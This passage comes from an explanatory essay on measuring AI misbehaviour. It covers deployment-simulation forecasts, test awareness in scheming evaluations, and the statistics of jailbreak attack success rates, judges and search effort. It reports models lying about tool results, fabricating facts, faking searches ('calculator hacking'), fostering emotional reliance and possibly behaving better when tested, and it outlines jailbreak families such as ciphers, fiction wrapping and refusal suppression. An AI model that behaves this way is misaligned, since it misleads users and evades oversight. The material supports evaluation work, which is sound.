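Williams and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which left little change for a simulation to predict. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than a rule that always predicts no change in 8. This comparison favours the simulation, since the rule is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed. Still, a developer mostly wants to know about changes, which the rule can never predict.

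Some of the individual forecasts, in failures per 100,000 responses, were these:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
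| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. It more than tripled, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. *Calculator hacking* means that a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It also more than tripled, but the simulation predicted a steep fall, and its forecast was 21 times too low. The simulation also failed to predict a rise of similar size in emotional reliance, which is more serious for the people concerned.

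OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a modest median error across all forecasts, a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. A developer who sees an alarming forecast can't tell in advance whether its error is modest or among the worst.

To find where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. Any gap between that replay and the real rates must come from the simulation, since the model and conversations are the same. The simulation caused most of the large errors. The software that generated the replies differed from the version that serves ChatGPT users, which the researchers say they have since fixed, and tools such as web search don't return the same results twice. Using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's accounted for an error of about 2.5-fold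 at most.

The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had one success. The researchers conclude in retrospect that a simulation would have exposed calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common failure.

### Conversations that the sample leaves out

The main results exclude business accounts, API traffic, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, the coding agent Codex, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. They also cover only people who let OpenAI use their conversations. Someone planning a crime has reason to use a Temporary Chat or withhold permission, so the sample probably contains too few of the people a red team tries to imitate.

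Sampling also misses rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. For the invented assistant with 10 million conversations a day, a failure could happen 50 times a day and still be barely detectable. Researchers can lower this limit by oversampling risky conversations and correcting the estimates afterwards.

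This complicates the argument from total harm. A failure with a tiny rate $r_i$ can still dominate the sum if its harm $h_i$ is large enough, as it would be for a nerve-agent attack. Estimating the sum then requires a rate that ordinary sampling can't measure.

### Tests that the model recognises

Another advantage of real conversations is that models seldom identify them as tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will have a misleadingly low failure rate in testing. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of test detection in GPT-5.2 across real traffic, simulated traffic and several conventional tests.

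They first showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It classed 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.12% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of each group of conventional tests. The copy seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

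A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of runs on a group of tests for scheming. Most of the scheming runs with such remarks came from one test, which gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. That test made up about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7%. The researchers found no such remarks in eight of the other 14 scheming tests.

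A broader measure counted any reasoning about how somebody would grade or oversee the model. Such reasoning appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, compared with 62% for the scheming tests and 76% for tests of whether the model cheats to earn a reward. So the simulation looks like ordinary use, at least to this model. Conventional tests vary widely, and a low failure rate on one of them deserves more suspicion if the model's reasoning often mentions the test.

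### Agents

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on files and websites that have changed since. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tool results. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls, and read-only access to network services. To test realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the simulator had all of it.

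OpenAI has used simulations of this kind for later models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from OpenAI's staff, so the result is a forecast for staff use of the agent and may not hold for public use.

### Public conversations as a substitute

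Outside researchers, who don't have ChatGPT's records, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting WildChat's creators publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues ran their method on 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Using the WildChat rates, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

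In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and looked at where the method fails. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at roughly the real rate, although no earlier model had behaved that way. But for six kinds of failure that they associate with agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for other failures. This is to be expected, since about two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

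Public conversations can also be used to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes scenarios to draw out misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

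That is surprising, since Petri looks for rare and serious failures and WildChat consists mostly of short everyday chats. A model's everyday failure rate may be a good guide to its behaviour under pressure, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so its agreement does little to rule out this bias.

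### Rates measured after release

Once a model is in use, a developer can measure prevalence directly. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues graded about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. The most common failure, presenting as fact something the model's own reasoning indicated was untrue, occurred in 322.3 of every 100,000 responses, or about one in 310. Of every 100,000 responses, 5.2 reinforced a user's delusions or mania and 4.6 contained extremist content.

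The lowest rates are the least certain. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for self-harm means about 26 responses in the whole sample, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. Errors by the judge are a bigger concern. If it wrongly flagged one in every 27,000 harmless responses, all 26 could be mistakes. Comparing the forecast with the outcome wouldn't reveal these mistakes, or failures the judge consistently overlooks, because the same judge graded both and would make the same errors each time.

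An average over all traffic can also make a problem look smaller than it is for the people who have it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that one ChatGPT message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If that share still held in March 2026, and if all the self-harm failures (3.7 in 100,000 across all traffic) were replies to such messages, then about 7% of those messages received an unsafe answer. This is a rough upper limit, since the two figures come from different samples and some of the failures may have been replies to other messages.

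The rate also varies over time for a given model. Williams and colleagues compared the weekly rates for each kind of failure and found that the typical variation while one model was in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of this variation may arise because OpenAI adjusts the model's standing instructions after release, and some presumably arises because users' requests change from week to week.

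Measurements after a model's release can differ from pre-release test results. In OpenAI's tests with simulated users in distress, 96.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies were acceptable on emotional reliance, down from 99.5% for its predecessor, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in a trial with real users and said it would look into the disparity.

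### Users who adapt

The main objection to forecasting from past traffic is that every user message in the record is a reaction to the old model. If someone asked for something dangerous, got a refusal and gave up, the record shows only a short conversation. The new model might have complied, and the conversation would then have continued quite differently. The record also contains no attempts to exploit weaknesses that only the new model has, because nobody had used it yet.

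Williams and colleagues have some evidence that this matters little for ordinary users. Replacing GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.2's made only a modest difference to the rates, and in early experiments they gained little by simulating several turns of conversation instead of one. But the two models were similar, and the measurements were taken one to three weeks after the release, which gave people little time to discover and share new tricks. The researchers warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Using the most recent conversations may reduce the error from gradual changes in use, but even those conversations come from people who hadn't yet used the new model.

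Attackers are a harder case because a small number of them can change the failure rate. The hypothetical assistant has 10 million conversations a day and fails in one of them. If a hundred people learned a jailbreak that always worked on the new version, and each used it ten times a day, there would be about 1,000 failures a day, but a forecast made by replaying the previous month's traffic would still be one a day.

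## What an attack success rate measures

Developers and researchers stage attacks on new models because records of past use can't show how a new model will withstand people who set out to break it. They start from a list of *goals*, usually requests that the model should refuse, and a generator turns each goal into one or more prompts. They usually summarize the results as the attack success rate, or ASR. Despite its name, ASR is in most cases the share of goals that the generator achieved, and a goal often counts as achieved if just one of many attacks succeeds.

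The ASR is related to both prevalence and existence. Let $g$ be a goal from a collection $G$, and let $A(g)$ be the distribution of prompts that the generator produces for it. One try at the goal succeeds with probability

$$q(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A(g)}[p(x)],$$

where $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $x$. With one try per goal, the expected ASR is the average of $q(g)$ over the goals. This has the same form as prevalence, except that a generator has taken the users' place. With many tries per goal, the ASR approaches the share of goals for which the generator has any working prompt at all, which is much closer to an existence claim. Researchers call both of these numbers "ASR".

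An ASR therefore depends on the generator, the model, the goals, the number of tries (the *attempt budget*) and the judge. The phrase "the model's ASR" specifies only the model.

### What the number estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) often use figures that measure different things. They compare this to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If the first figure is survival after two years and the second is survival after three, nobody should conclude that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part.

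In the paper's framework, an ASR is an estimate, just as a trial's survival rate is an estimate for patients outside the trial. The threat model determines what the ASR estimates, so it has to specify what counts as success, which distribution the goals come from and how many tries count, as well as the attacker's access and resources. A comparison of two ASRs is meaningful if the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which the paper calls *conceptual coherence*, and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own quantity. Statistical significance guarantees neither condition. A larger sample reduces the random error in both numbers, but it doesn't correct for a difference in the number of tries or a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on the other.

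### Two generators and two models

Imagine two models, A and B, and two generators, one weak and one strong. The goals are the same throughout, each goal gets one try, and the judge makes no mistakes. The success rates are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | 2% | 10% |
| Strong generator | 60% | 30% |

A fails a fifth as often as B against the weak generator, but twice as often against the strong one. Suppose A's developer tested with the weak generator, B's developer tested with the strong one, and each published the result. A reader would see 2% for A and 30% for B and conclude that A is 15 times safer. Both figures are correct, but comparing them doesn't show whether A or B is safer, because they come from different generators.

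Even with all four numbers, we can't say which model is safer without knowing who attacks. If a share $w$ of attacks comes from the strong generator, A fails at a rate of $0.02 + 0.58w$ and B at a rate of $0.10 + 0.20w$. These rates are equal when $w$ is about 0.21. A is safer below that value, and B is safer above it. Someone worried about a single expert needs only the bottom row.

Real results can resemble this table. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two families of attack on the same 100 goals with the same judge. In one family, a second model keeps rewording the request. In the other, the attacker teaches the model a cipher and then makes the request in it. The best rewording attack succeeded on 69% of goals with Mistral-7B and 75% with Qwen3-0.6B, so Mistral looked slightly safer. The best cipher attack succeeded on 81%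 with Mistral and 52% with Qwen. These results are good evidence that the difference between the models depends on the attack, but they don't firmly prove a reversal, because chance could explain the six-point gap.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It covers 6,830 attempts, across 13 models, to plant malicious instructions in one of two kinds of material that an AI agent reads. The more dangerous place differed between models. A statistical analysis that let the effect of switching places vary by model fitted the results far better than one that assumed the same effect for every model, with a test statistic of 1,036 against a significance threshold of about 21.

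### Testing every generator on every model

The remedy is a *crossed design*, in which every generator attacks every model with the same goals, budget and judge. Row averages then show how strong each generator is, and column averages show how vulnerable each model is. In the invented table, the weak generator averages 6% and the strong one 45%, while model A averages 31% and model B 20%. The design also shows the *interaction*, which is how much a generator's advantage depends on the model. Switching to the strong generator adds 58 points for A but only 20 for B. With only the two published figures, a reader can't tell how much of the 28-point gap comes from the models and how much from the generators.

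Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used such a design in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers wouldn't refuse. Each attacker pursued 50 goals against each target, with up to 25 tries per goal. More capable models were better attackers and, in most cases, harder targets. For a given target, the success rate depended on the gap in general ability between the two models and dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

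A red team that never improves should see its success rate fall as the models it attacks become more capable, though attackers who upgrade to newer models themselves may not. Capability doesn't fully explain success rates, however. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks much better than would be expected from their general ability, but later Llama models did not.

A crossed design can't explain why one model is more vulnerable than another, since any two models differ in size, age and training. Its results also may not hold for an untested generator, which might reverse the order again. And the design reveals an interaction only if the analysis allows for one. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analyses 20,812 attacks to see how a red team's instructions affect its success. Its main statistical model gives each target its own baseline but assumes that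 a given instruction has the same effect on all of them. An instruction that helped against one model and hurt against another could therefore appear to make no difference.

### Attacks and prompts chosen with one model in mind

Many attacks involve tuning, in which the attacker tries prompts on a model and keeps what works. Using those prompts on the same model is a *direct* attack, and using them on a different model is a *transfer* attack. If the strong generator in the table consists of prompts that somebody tuned on A, its 60% on A comes from a direct attack and its 30% on B comes from a transfer attack. In that case, B's advantage might disappear if somebody put the same effort into tuning prompts on B.

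The fair way to compare two models' attack success rates depends on the threat. Evaluators should try the same fixed prompts on both models to find out what happens when people copy a jailbreak from the internet. To find out what a determined attacker could do, they should tune the attack separately for each model, with equal effort.

Choosing test prompts because an earlier model failed on them introduces the same bias. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of prompts, and their failures are independent. Out of 10,000 prompts, each fails on 1,000, and they have 100 failures in common. If the developer turns the old model's 1,000 failures into a test set, the old model fails on all of it and the new one on 10%. The new model seems ten times safer, although both fail equally often on the original prompts. A test set made from the new model's failures would make the old model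 seem ten times safer.

Running the old model again on the collected prompts may correct part of this error. If it had a 10% chance of failing on every prompt, it would fail on only about 10% of the collected ones the second time. But if it always fails on those 1,000 prompts and never on the rest, it would fail on all of them again, and the error would remain. Real models also tend to share weaknesses, which makes the error smaller. If the new model failed on half of the old one's failures, it would look only twice as safe. The bias can affect any comparison between a new model and the models whose failures supplied the prompts, including on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts. A developer who wants a fair comparison has to choose the prompts without regard to either model's answers.

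Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same problem in tests of language understanding. They removed the questions that one chosen model found easy, then scored 18 models on the rest. Scores fell further for models built from the same base as the chosen one, and the ranking depended on which model they chose. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. The scores were so close together that a few answers could change a model's rank.

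The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions that human annotators disagreed on. A collection of past safety failures may have a similar fault, because it includes both clear failures and borderline answers that one judge happened to flag.

### Requests that aren't harmful

Some goals are in the test by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies, for a widely cited comparison of jailbreaks. Even with no jailbreak and only one answer per request, the reported success rates ranged from 31% to 52% across models and reached 80% to 94% in some categories.

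Many of the requests were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Of the ten requests about political activities, there was only one where complying would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Several asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, so a model that simply said yes might count as jailbroken.

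Harmless goals inflate the ASR and also hide differences between models. Suppose 30% of the goals are harmless and every model answers them. On the rest, one model fails 1% of the time and another 10%. Their ASRs are

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.01 = 30.7\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.10 = 37\%.$$

On this test, a tenfold difference in safety shows up as a ratio of 1.2. A developer could also improve its score by training the model to refuse innocent questions.

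Comparing attack success rates between kinds of harm has a related problem. If attacks succeed on 80% of political goals and 20% of violent ones, the model may be worse at resisting attacks with political goals, or those goals may be easier to achieve. Nobody has a standard way to make the goals equally difficult. The rates would be comparable if both sets of goals came from what real users ask, but most goals come from the people who build the test. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who do this work and concluded that the interviewees' idea of risk tends to overlook who is using the model and in what context.

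### How many tries

When one success is enough, more tries mean a higher ASR. Suppose each try at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One try fails with probability $1-p$, so all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance of success is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392.

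The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model answers. For each goal, they took eight answers at each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one. They reported an ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 model. A well-known rival attack, which adds a computed string of text to the request, reached 31%, but it got only one answer per goal. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try is almost certain to succeed at least once in 392 tries, so comparing these two rates can't show which attack is better.

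To investigate this result, Chouldechova and colleagues ran their tests of Llama 2 at different temperatures. They concluded that the high ASR came from combining very random settings with many tries. In another experiment, they sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison, without any jailbreak, and took 50 answers to each at a very high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 tries, and most stayed below 60%.

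The 83% is a poor measure of how dangerous Llama 2 is, because many of the requests were harmless and the judge may have misread garbled answers. But the experiment does show that if a jailbreak gets 50 tries, its makers should compare it with 50 plain requests.

Changing the budget can reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that wraps the request in fiction and another that repeatedly rewrites it. On the model Vicuna, the fiction attack succeeded on 32% of goals with one answer per goal, and the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both could use at most five answers per goal, the fiction attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The number of answers may not fully explain the reversal, because the researchers also cut the rewriting attack from five separate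 searches to one.

An attacker can also get more tries by using several versions of an attack. Maple and colleagues tested 36 versions of the cipher attack on Mistral-7B. The attack success rate was 16% for an attacker who picks a version at random (the average across versions), 81% for one who already knows which version is best, and 100% for one who tries them all, since at least one version worked for each goal.

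### What the average hides

Like prevalence, an attack success rate (ASR) averaged over goals doesn't show whether failures are spread across many goals or concentrated in a few, and the difference matters when an attacker gets several tries. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 goals. Against the first model, each try has an independent 10% chance of success on every goal. Against the second, attacks always succeed on ten goals and never on the other 90. Both models have an ASR of 10% with one try per goal. With 20 tries, the first model's ASR rises to about 88%, because $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, while the second's stays at 10%.

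Anyone who put the average of 10% into the formula would predict 88% for both. The correct calculation applies the formula to each goal and then takes the average:

$$\text{ASR}_k = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G}\left[1 - (1 - q(g))^k\right].$$

Using the average success rate instead overestimates the result for two or more tries whenever the goals differ in difficulty. Estimating each goal's rate separately can underestimate it. If a goal never succeeds in 100 tries, its estimated rate is zero, so the formula predicts that it never will, although its true rate might be one in 500. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which predictions of this kind for 1,000 tries were too low by 12 percentage points on average.

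The spread of success rates across goals can matter more than the average. In one study, a model trained to write adversarial text did better against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try than random changes to letters and capitalisation. By the fifteenth try, the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 75% for the attacking model. A defender who looked only at single-try rates would have focused on the wrong attack.

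The formula also assumes that tries are independent, which often isn't true. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula predicts, while one who resends the same prompt to a model at temperature zero will do worse, since the answer should be the same every time.

### Different judges, different results

So far the judge has mostly been perfect. A real judge wrongly flags some harmless answers and misses some harmful ones. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate on a single try, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR is then

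$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

They give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's answers. On the first model's answers, the judge could catch 76% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. On the second model's answers, it could catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%, which gives 60%. The second model then looks clearly worse, even though the models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both.

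Judges can disagree far more than this. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges to score eight attacks on three models. The first and simplest counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing. One attack, which translated the requests into languages that models handle poorly, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the first judge, 62.7% according to the second and 2.7% according to the third. It ranked first among the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third.

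The researchers then read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Those 31 neither refused nor helped. The third judge was not stricter in every case, however. It counted the fiction attack as successful 37.3% of the time, while the classifier never did.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of judge can change which model seems safer. They gave eight judges the same 1,040 answers to one attack, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. One of the researchers labelled every answer by hand and found success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, too close to tell apart. A classifier from HarmBench, a popular collection of harmful requests, made Llama-3 look safer, with rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama-2 look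 safer, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. Of these two differences, only the moderation tool's was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The two tools made different mistakes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 answers that the researcher had labelled as successes, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the researcher had not labelled as successes. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool receives only the answer, and it seems to have flagged these refusals because of their subject.

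High overall agreement among judges can conceal disagreement about which attacks succeeded. All eight judges agreed on about 89% of the 1,040 answers, rejecting 918 and accepting ten. But they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes the researcher found.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. One judge may score whether the model complied with the request, and another whether the response could hurt anybody. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two judges flagged the story for violence and two others treated it as a parody. Researchers seldom settle such questions in advance. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

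### A judge's mistakes add up

False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, as they could have in the experiment by Angell and colleagues. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each answer, independently of the others, a perfectly safe model has an expected attack success rate of 98% after 392 tries per goal.

Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, in plain words. Every request drew at least one answer without a refusal phrase, so the simplest judge gave an ASR of 100%. The classifier gave 80% and the language-model judge 50%. One of the researchers informally reviewed the answers and put the figure at about 42%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. Repeating the requests made the model fail more often, but by much less than the first two judges indicated.

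*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar effect for *best-of-N*, an attack that makes many random changes to a prompt and keeps the most harmful answer. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of any attack before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The study also checked four judges against 6,642 human labels and found them barely better than chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. This result makes the judges look worse than they are, because the labellers saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, so the set had few easy cases such as plain refusals.

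The judges' accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. In a crossed design, a model that seems unusually weak against one attack may seem so only because its responses to that attack are unusually hard to judge. Adding judges doesn't reliably help, since on some goals almost all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

A judge that misses successful attacks can distort an ASR just as badly. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that three language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers in the same set. The worst would report less than a tenth of the true number of successes. A trained classifier caught 97% but flagged enough harmless answers to overstate the number of successes by about 17%.

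Randomness in the judge's verdicts also affects the ASR. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) collected ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted it as a success only if all ten were "harmful", which lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared with the judge's temperature at zero, which shows that the judge's randomness had caused it. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout, although the test used only ten goals.

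If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can correct a single-try ASR by solving the earlier equation for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{t - f}.$$

The correction gives a failure rate of 50% for both of the models that appeared to fail 46% and 60% of the time. To use it, evaluators need people to label a sample of answers for each combination of attack and model, including answers that the judge marked as harmless. The correction works poorly for rare failures. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a small error in the estimate of $f$ can change the result by more than the true rate.

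### What an ASR is good for

An ASR is most useful for tracking one system under a fixed test. A developer can run the same attacks on the same goals, with the same budget and the same version of the judge, before and after changing a filter. If the ASR falls from 30% to 10% over several hundred goals, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it can't come from the attacks, goals or budget, which didn't change. The developer should still have people check some answers from both versions, because the judge might misclassify a new style of refusal.

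As with the blackmail test, training on the test's prompts can improve the score without making the model safer elsewhere. Developers can guard against this by keeping some goals and attacks secret from the people who train the model, and by adding new ones from time to time. They then need to retest the old system on each new set, since its earlier score came from a different test.

Very large differences between attacks can also be detected with a poorly chosen judge. Wan and colleagues compared the attack from their main experiment, which works through the prompt, with one that alters the model's internals to suppress refusals. All eight judges scored the second attack higher, by between 58 and 91 points, so only the size of the gap is uncertain. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so this is enough to show that its refusals offer little protection against someone with the skill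 to alter it.

A high ASR also gives a rough minimum for what an attacker with the same means could achieve. If the strong generator really succeeds on 60% of goals with model A, anyone who has it can expect about the same rate on similar goals. A low ASR doesn't give a maximum, because another attacker may have a better generator or try for longer.

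## How much effort a failure takes to find

Even if somebody eventually breaks every model, it matters whether that takes ten minutes or a month. *Search effort* is the time, money or number of attempts that a specified attacker needs to reach a specified level of success. Measuring it can distinguish between two models that both have failures.

Let $\text{ASR}(b)$ be the share of goals that the attacker achieves with a budget of $b$ per goal. The search effort for a success level $s$ is the smallest budget that reaches it:

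$$E(s) = \min\{b : \text{ASR}(b) \ge s\}.$$

Search effort is the $b$ needed to reach a given success rate, whereas most tests fix $b$ in advance and report how often the attack succeeds. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) points out that success rates can hide differences in effort. If an attack succeeds on every goal against two models but takes ten times as much work on one of them, both have an ASR of 100%. The paper measures work in computing operations. Query counts can mislead because an attack that runs its own large model may use far more computation per query than a simple script.

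A simpler measure is the average cost of a success. *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's total spending by the number of successes, which equals the average budget per goal divided by the ASR. An attacker who spends $2 per goal and succeeds on 5% of goals spends $40 per success. Like an ASR, this average doesn't show whether the successes are spread across many goals or concentrated in a few. If they are concentrated, an attacker may be unable to achieve some of the other goals however much they spend.

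*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) includes effort in the attack success rate. A success on the first step counts in full, and later successes are discounted by an amount that grows as the square of the number of extra steps. This gives a single score for ranking models, but a model that fails on the first step for a few goals can score the same as one that fails only after several steps for every goal. A patient attacker would much prefer to attack the second model, so it is better to report success and effort separately.

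### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI measures search effort in hours of expert work. In December 2025, it reported a 40-fold increase in this effort between two leading systems released six months apart. Its red team took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse on the first system and over 7 hours on the second. The two jailbreaks performed similarly, so the comparison holds the success level roughly constant.

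Xander Davies, who leads a red team at AISI, said in his conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that six months earlier he would have been very happy to hear that a model would take seven hours to jailbreak. But he called time "a pretty rough metric".

The two times cover different kinds of work. It took 10 minutes to find and apply a vulnerability that was already public, and 7 hours to develop a new jailbreak. The shorter time leaves out the original discoverer's work, which accounts for part of the 40-fold gap. If somebody published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next person might need only minutes for that system too.

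Luck is another problem, because AISI reports one time for each system. Suppose that finding a jailbreak is a matter of chance, with the same probability of success in every minute of searching. Two equally strong models would then give times that differ by a factor of $r$ or more with probability

$$\frac{2}{1+r}.$$

Luck alone would produce at least a 42-fold difference about 5% of the time, so it probably doesn't explain AISI's result. It would produce at least a tenfold difference 18% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real experts learn as they search, but they are a good reason to have several people search independently before ranking models by the hours needed to find a failure.

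### Subject, developer and access

The same model can be hard to break on one subject and easy on another. Davies described a model that took his team about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The effort also depends on access to the model. According to a summary published with the talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. People who download an open-weight model can suppress its refusals and, as AISI points out, switch off the filters around it, and the developer can't repair their copies.

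The improvement from 10 minutes to 7 hours therefore applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects on a well-defended system. AISI found much less progress elsewhere. *Risk Under Pressure* similarly reports that the overall effort needed for attacks can rise while some kinds of harm remain much easier to elicit than others.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks people devised in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into them. Panfilov and colleagues found a stronger link between capability and resistance, but they used models as the attackers. A more capable target may be a greater obstacle to a model than to an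 experienced person.

In spring 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. According to The Decoder, it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The seven-hour result from the year before was on a different subject, so the similar times don't show that defences had stopped improving. If cybersecurity was among the subjects on which Davies's team had broken the safeguards in 10 minutes, six hours would be a large improvement.

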